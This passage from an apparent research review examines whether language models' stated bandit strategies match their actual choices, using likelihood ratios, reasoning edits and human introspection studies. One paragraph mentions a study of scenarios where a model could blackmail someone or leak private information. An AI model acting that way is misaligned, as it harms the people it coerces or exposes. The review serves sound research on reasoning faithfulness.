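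Two controls help rule out other causes of a shift. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) pairs each changed value with a placebo edit that keeps the meaning. In a bandit task, the placebo could replace "0.40" with "40%". The paper also keeps responses without a readable answer in the analysis, counting them as failures in one version and as missing in another. With more than two arms, the researcher should count only switches to B, since a switch from A to a third arm suggests the edit merely disturbed the model. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) likewise builds each edit around a known target answer and counts only changes to that target.

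Edits can also insert text that the model would not have written. If the prompt lists 4 successes in 10 plays of B, a competent model would almost never write that B averages 0.70. Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters in scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information. Sentences written by hand or copied from other contexts mostly had effects near zero. Sentences that the model itself generated at that point, with the intended meaning, had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. An edit that doesn't change the choice may therefore show only that the model disregarded text it would not have written.

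A different history avoids the contradiction. Suppose B gave a reward on 1 of its first ten plays and 7 of its next ten, while A gave rewards at a steady rate of 0.55. The statements "B averages 0.40" and "B has averaged 0.70 over its last ten plays" are both true, and the model might write either. The researcher can sample the next sentence many times from the same history and earlier text, sort the samples by the figure they contain, and compare the choices that follow. Because only the randomness of token sampling determines which figure the model writes, any difference in the choices must come from the sampled sentence, although its other wording may contribute as well as the figure.

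## How much a matching or conflicting report should count

A report is evidence that a model runs a certain algorithm only if the model would be less likely to give that report when running a different one. The likelihood ratio measures this as the probability of the report if the model runs the algorithm, divided by its probability if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds that the model runs the algorithm before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it.

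In an invented example, a researcher gives even odds that a model uses directed exploration. The statement "I follow UCB" appears in 90% of reports from models that use directed exploration and 70% of reports from models that don't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, so the statement raises the probability of directed exploration only from 50% to 56%. The researcher then edits the uncertainty bonus in the model's reasoning, and the choice changes as UCB predicts. If the probability of that change is 0.8 in models that use directed exploration and 0.1 in the rest, the likelihood ratio is 8, and the probability of directed exploration rises from 56% to 91%.

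The table shows the effect of each possible result alone, starting from even odds.

| Result (invented numbers) | Probability with directed exploration | Probability without it | Ratio | Probability of directed exploration afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says "UCB" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 56% |
| Doesn't say "UCB" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Edit changes the choice | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| Edit doesn't change the choice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 18% |

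Because most models say "UCB" either way, a model's failure to say it is more informative than its saying it.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two results are independent, given whether the model uses directed exploration. Repeated answers to the same question violate this assumption. Multiplying by 1.29 for each of ten reports of "UCB" would raise a probability of 50% to over 92%, although ten repetitions of a textbook phrase provide little more evidence than one.

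Researchers could estimate the likelihoods by fine-tuning some copies of a model on the choices of UCB players and others on the choices of players with no bonus, then counting how often each group says "UCB". The rate in the no-bonus group depends on which players it includes, since a model that has learned Thompson sampling may claim UCB more often than one that has learned to be greedy.

### Why agreement can be cheap

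Textbook descriptions of bandit play are common in training data, so a model may name UCB as its strategy regardless of how it chooses. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, discussed a similar problem with clinicians and stockbrokers, whose stated weights partly agreed with the weights fitted to their judgements. These professionals had learned in training how to weigh each factor, and could probably have given the same weights before seeing any cases. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed asking them in advance, or asking about the average or ideal colleague, and counting only how much the self-report improves prediction beyond those answers. A language model can likewise be asked for its strategy before the game, or asked how a competent player would play.

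Vague statements should count for little. A model with a learning rate of 0.1 is about as likely to report "I balance exploration and exploitation" as one with a learning rate of 0.6, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A specific statement can count for much more, even if models rarely make it. Suppose 20% of the models that abandon an arm after three losses in a row report doing so, and 1% of other models report the same. The likelihood ratio is then 20, so the report raises the probability that a model follows this rule from 50% to about 95%.

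The wording of the question matters for the same reason. *Verbal Reports as Data* (Ericsson and Simon, 1980) compares three ways of learning that a person used a certain subgoal. The person can say yes when the researcher names the subgoal, name it when asked whether they used any, or mention it unprompted while describing what they did. The content is the same in all three, but the evidence gets stronger from the first to the last, because a person can say yes without remembering anything about their thinking. "Did you give unfamiliar arms a bonus?" is a poor question for a model because it invites the same kind of yes.

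A model can also infer its strategy from choices in its context. Plunkett and colleagues prevented this by using separate conversations. The inferred strategy may be correct, but the fitted parameters come from the same choices, so the two aren't independent evidence even when they agree.

### What people can and cannot report

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

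The same paper describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that shows where such explanations may come from. The researchers varied five facts in a job applicant's file, such as whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants read the file, rated her on four qualities, and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed the effects from one-line descriptions of the facts.

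| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with the true effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants and the observers seem to have relied on the same common theories of cause and effect, which were right about intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of self-observation if observers can match it. The outside-reader control for language models applies the same standard.

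Ericsson and Simon replied that many of these questions asked about things people had never attended to. For example, a person in one condition of an experiment can't remember why they behaved differently from people in another condition, because they never made that comparison. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what is in short-term memory while they work on a task, such as the intermediate results of a multiplication, but not highly practised steps, which bypass that memory. A report that omits a step is therefore weak evidence that the step didn't happen.

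*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found that people could describe some choices very well. Participants made 100 choices between two homes or two films, each described in a table of nine attributes. Afterwards they reported how much each attribute had counted and which of three shortcuts they had used, such as choosing based on a single attribute.

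The correlation between a person's reported and fitted weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44 for homes. Between 35% and 47% of participants reported the right combination of shortcuts, compared with 17% expected by chance. Observers who saw all of a person's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, did worse than the participants on both measures.

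These findings fit together if people report best on what they attended to. The attributes were laid out in a table, but nobody thought to consider the position of the stockings. In a bandit prompt, the rewards and play counts are like the attributes, and the order of the arms is like the position of the stockings. A model's statement that it compared averages should therefore count for more than its failure to mention order or perseveration. Researchers should measure the effects of order and perseveration from the choices.

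Other parts of the human research don't carry over to written model reasoning:

- Ericsson and Simon's argument relies on speech drawing on the same short-term memory that the task uses. A language model's internal activity can carry intermediate results that it never writes down.
- Thinking aloud seems to disturb people little. Wurgaft and colleagues cite a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that it changes behaviour. Written reasoning can change a language model's fitted exploration from negative to strongly positive.
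- A person questioned after a task may remember some of it, unlike a model questioned in a fresh conversation.

Language models also have an advantage as subjects, because a researcher can return one to exactly the same history, change a sentence and let it choose again.

### Finding the cause of a conflict

A conflict can come from the researcher's methods as well as from the model. The table lists the causes in the order to check them, because each check works only if the researcher has dealt with the causes above it. For example, the researcher can't tell whether a model failed to carry out its rule if the coder recorded the wrong rule.

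| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| Miscoded report | A second coder, working blind, writes a rule that picks different arms |
| Choices fitted under another condition | The conflict shrinks when the researcher fits choices from the condition that produced the report |
| Missing term in the fitted model | Games simulated from the fit lack a pattern found in the real choices, and an added term restores it |
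| Failed execution | The model writes the rule but miscalculates or picks another arm, and follows the rule when a program handles the difficult step |
| Report unrelated to the process | The conflict survives the other checks, and changing the stated reason in the text doesn't change the choice |

Ericsson and Simon describe a dispute from the 1960s in which a conflict disappeared at the first of these checks. Verplanck and Oskamp asked people to sort illustrated cards into two piles and state the rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct sorting, people sorted 71.8% of the cards correctly but gave a correct or related rule on only 48.4% of trials. Dulany and O'Connell later pointed out that guessing alone gets half the cards right. Someone who knew the answer on 43.6% of trials and guessed on the rest would score 71.8%, so people's knowledge and their stated rules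 agreed fairly well.

When the experimenters rewarded correct rules instead, people gave a correct rule on 92.8% of trials but sorted only 76.8% of the cards correctly. The rules were ambiguous when applied to the pictures on the cards, and new participants who were told the rules in advance made just as many errors. People said where they would put a card and then put it somewhere else on only 11 of 34,408 trials.

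Building the prompt from separate parts makes it easier to check for a difference in conditions. *Do Language Models Mix?* has a block of text each for the reasoning instruction, the random-number tool and the history, so an experimenter can change one and keep the rest.

Terms missing from fitted models have probably made accurate human reports look wrong. According to Morris and colleagues, earlier studies assumed that everyone combines all the attributes in a weighted sum, but only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants did. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates preferences together with a bias towards the previous action and a rate of lapses, meaning choices unrelated to either values or history. A fitted model may be missing a term if choices simulated from it differ from the real ones. In *Assessing mentalization in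 humans and large language models* (2026), GPT-5 played a repeated game against an employer. Simulations from the model that best fit GPT-5's choices reproduced how often it worked and what it earned, but not how often it switched.

If a model's report is unrelated to the process that produces its choices, an influence may change the report without changing the choices, or the reverse. Both happened in the risk-taking experiments in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*.

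An invented data set shows how the checks work together. A model plays a two-armed game and outputs the report, "I pick the machine with the best average, plus a bonus for the one I've played less, until I've played both five times." A researcher writes a program from this report and fits φ, the directed exploration parameter, both to the model's choices and to the program's. The last column counts the rounds in which the model's choice differs from the stated rule's.

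| After this step | φ, model | φ, program | Disagreements in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks yet | −0.20 | 0.50 | 380 |
| Recode the report | −0.20 | 0.30 | 330 |
| Use choices from the same condition | 0.05 | 0.30 | 190 |
| Add perseveration (ρ) to both fits | 0.20 | 0.32 | 190 |
| Correct the model's arithmetic | 0.38 | 0.32 | 70 |

At first the report looks false, because it describes a bonus for the less familiar machine, which the model seems to avoid. A second coder then notices that the first coder left out the report's condition "until I've played both five times". The researcher then finds that the report came from games with reasoning, while the choices came from a prompt that forbade it, and switches to the choices from the games with reasoning.

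The new fit predicts switching on 24% of rounds, but the model switches on only 12%. Adding ρ corrects this and raises φ, because the fit had underestimated the bonus by ignoring the model's tendency to repeat choices. The number of disagreements stays at 190 because it doesn't depend on the fit. On 120 of those rounds, the model wrote down both scores but made an arithmetic error. When a program corrects the numbers and lets the model continue, the model picks the arm its rule favours.

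Of the 70 remaining disagreements, 60 occur after the model has played both machines five times. The model still adds the bonus in its reasoning then, and editing the bonus still changes its choice. In a fresh conversation, it recommends the same five-play limit to any player. The report therefore describes the bonus correctly, but the limit seems to be general advice that does not affect the model's choices. Removing the limit from the program would eliminate most of the remaining disagreements, but the program would then represent the researcher's correction instead of the model's report.

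### Trusting the fit, the reasoning or neither

A fit uses every choice, gives numerical predictions and doesn't depend on how a coder reads a sentence. The best evidence for trusting a fit comes from the button-pressing study by Guiomar and colleagues. Their model predicted held-out choices better than each player's own button frequencies did, for all 38 combinations of player and condition. The parameters also had distinct effects. When the researchers took the optimal player's fit and made its final guess less sensitive to the evidence, losses from poor guesses rose by 39 percentage points, but losses from poor evidence gathering didn't change.

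Not every fit passes such tests. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, the parameters fitted to language models were only weakly and partly related to the behaviour they should have predicted. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* cautions that choices can look like noisy comparisons of values even if the model never computes those values.

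Reasoning written before a choice can affect that choice directly, and it can contain rules that standard learning models leave out, such as counting consecutive losses. It is most credible when editing a stated reason changes the choice in the predicted direction. Even then, it is evidence only about choices made after reasoning, and it may omit influences such as the order of the arms.

A third approach compares how well the stated strategy and the fitted model predict held-out choices. *Decoding Latent Decision Strategies from Think-Aloud Protocols* used formal model selection to check strategies extracted from people's speech. Morris and colleagues scored each person's reported method by dividing its estimated probability by that of the best-fitting method. A score of 1 means that the person named the best-fitting method, and guessing would give 0.23 or 0.24. The average score was about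 0.5.

A rule such as "pick the best average" needs an error rate before a researcher can score it this way, because otherwise a single mismatch gives the whole sequence a probability of zero. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the stated rule matched 90% of the model's earlier choices in a two-armed game. The researcher then assigns 90% probability to the arm the rule picks and 10% to the other. If the rule matches 90 of 100 held-out choices, the whole sequence is about 24 times as probable under the rule as under a fitted model that assigns the actual choices a typical probability of 70%.

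The best default is to compare how well the verbalized strategy and the fitted parameters predict the language model's choices, because this doesn't assume in advance that either account is right. The comparison should also include simple rules, such as repeating the last choice. However, a winning score shows only that an account predicts choices well.

### Does better prediction reveal the mechanism?

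In *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (September 2026), Xie tested this on simulated bandit players whose rules were known exactly. One task had four arms with drifting payoffs, and the other had a grid of 25 squares where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. In the condition below, the players made 10% of their choices at random and based the rest only on what they had learned from rewards.

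Xie compared several ways of predicting these players' choices, including a learning model whose only parameters were a learning rate and an inverse temperature, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on players' choices. In the crucial test, Xie replaced each player's past rewards with another player's and kept the choices the same. Xie then measured how much the change in each predictor's probabilities differed from the change in the probabilities given by the player's true rule. An error of 0 means the two changes were identical.

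| Task | Predictor | Typical probability given to the actual choice | Error after swapping rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four drifting arms | Learning model | 57% | 0.41 |
| Four drifting arms | Llama | 68% | 0.54 |
| Grid of 25 squares | Learning model | 11% | 0.49 |
| Grid of 25 squares | Llama | 14% | 0.37 |

With drifting arms, Llama predicted choices better but responded less accurately to the changed rewards. On the grid, it did better on both measures. Better prediction therefore doesn't guarantee a better guide to mechanism, though the two can occur together.

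Accurate prediction can mislead, because a model can predict a player's choices without responding to rewards as the player does. A version of Llama trained without any rewards gave the actual choices with drifting arms a typical probability of 62%, higher than the learning model's, even though the learning model had the rewards. Past choices carry information about rewards because players tend to stay with arms that have rewarded them, and a predictor can use that pattern.

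Knowing the right equations wasn't enough to identify the parameters either. When Xie fitted the players' own type of rule to the drifting-arm choices, 85% to 97% of players, depending on the condition, had several sets of parameters that fitted exactly equally well. One reason is that the players' rule used only the ranking of the arms, so small changes in a parameter often didn't change the choices.

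Xie trained Llama only once per condition, which limits the comparison. The learning model also uses the same update rule as the drifting-arm players, which may help explain its smaller error there.

Xie needed simulated players to know the correct response to changed rewards. With a language model, the researcher can change the reward log and ask the model itself to choose again. Suppose a fit gives a learning rate of 0.5, but the model reports that it averages all results. Arm A has ten results, its first and last rewards were both 1, and the model currently chooses A half the time. With an inverse temperature of 5, the two accounts predict these changes:

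| Edit to the log | A chosen, if the fit is right | A chosen, if the report is right |
|---|---|---|
| Last reward from A changed to 0 | 8% | 38% |
| First reward from A changed to 0 | 50% | 38% |

If the model chooses A about 38% of the time after either edit, its report is a better description of how it learns than the fit is, even if the fit predicted the held-out choices better.
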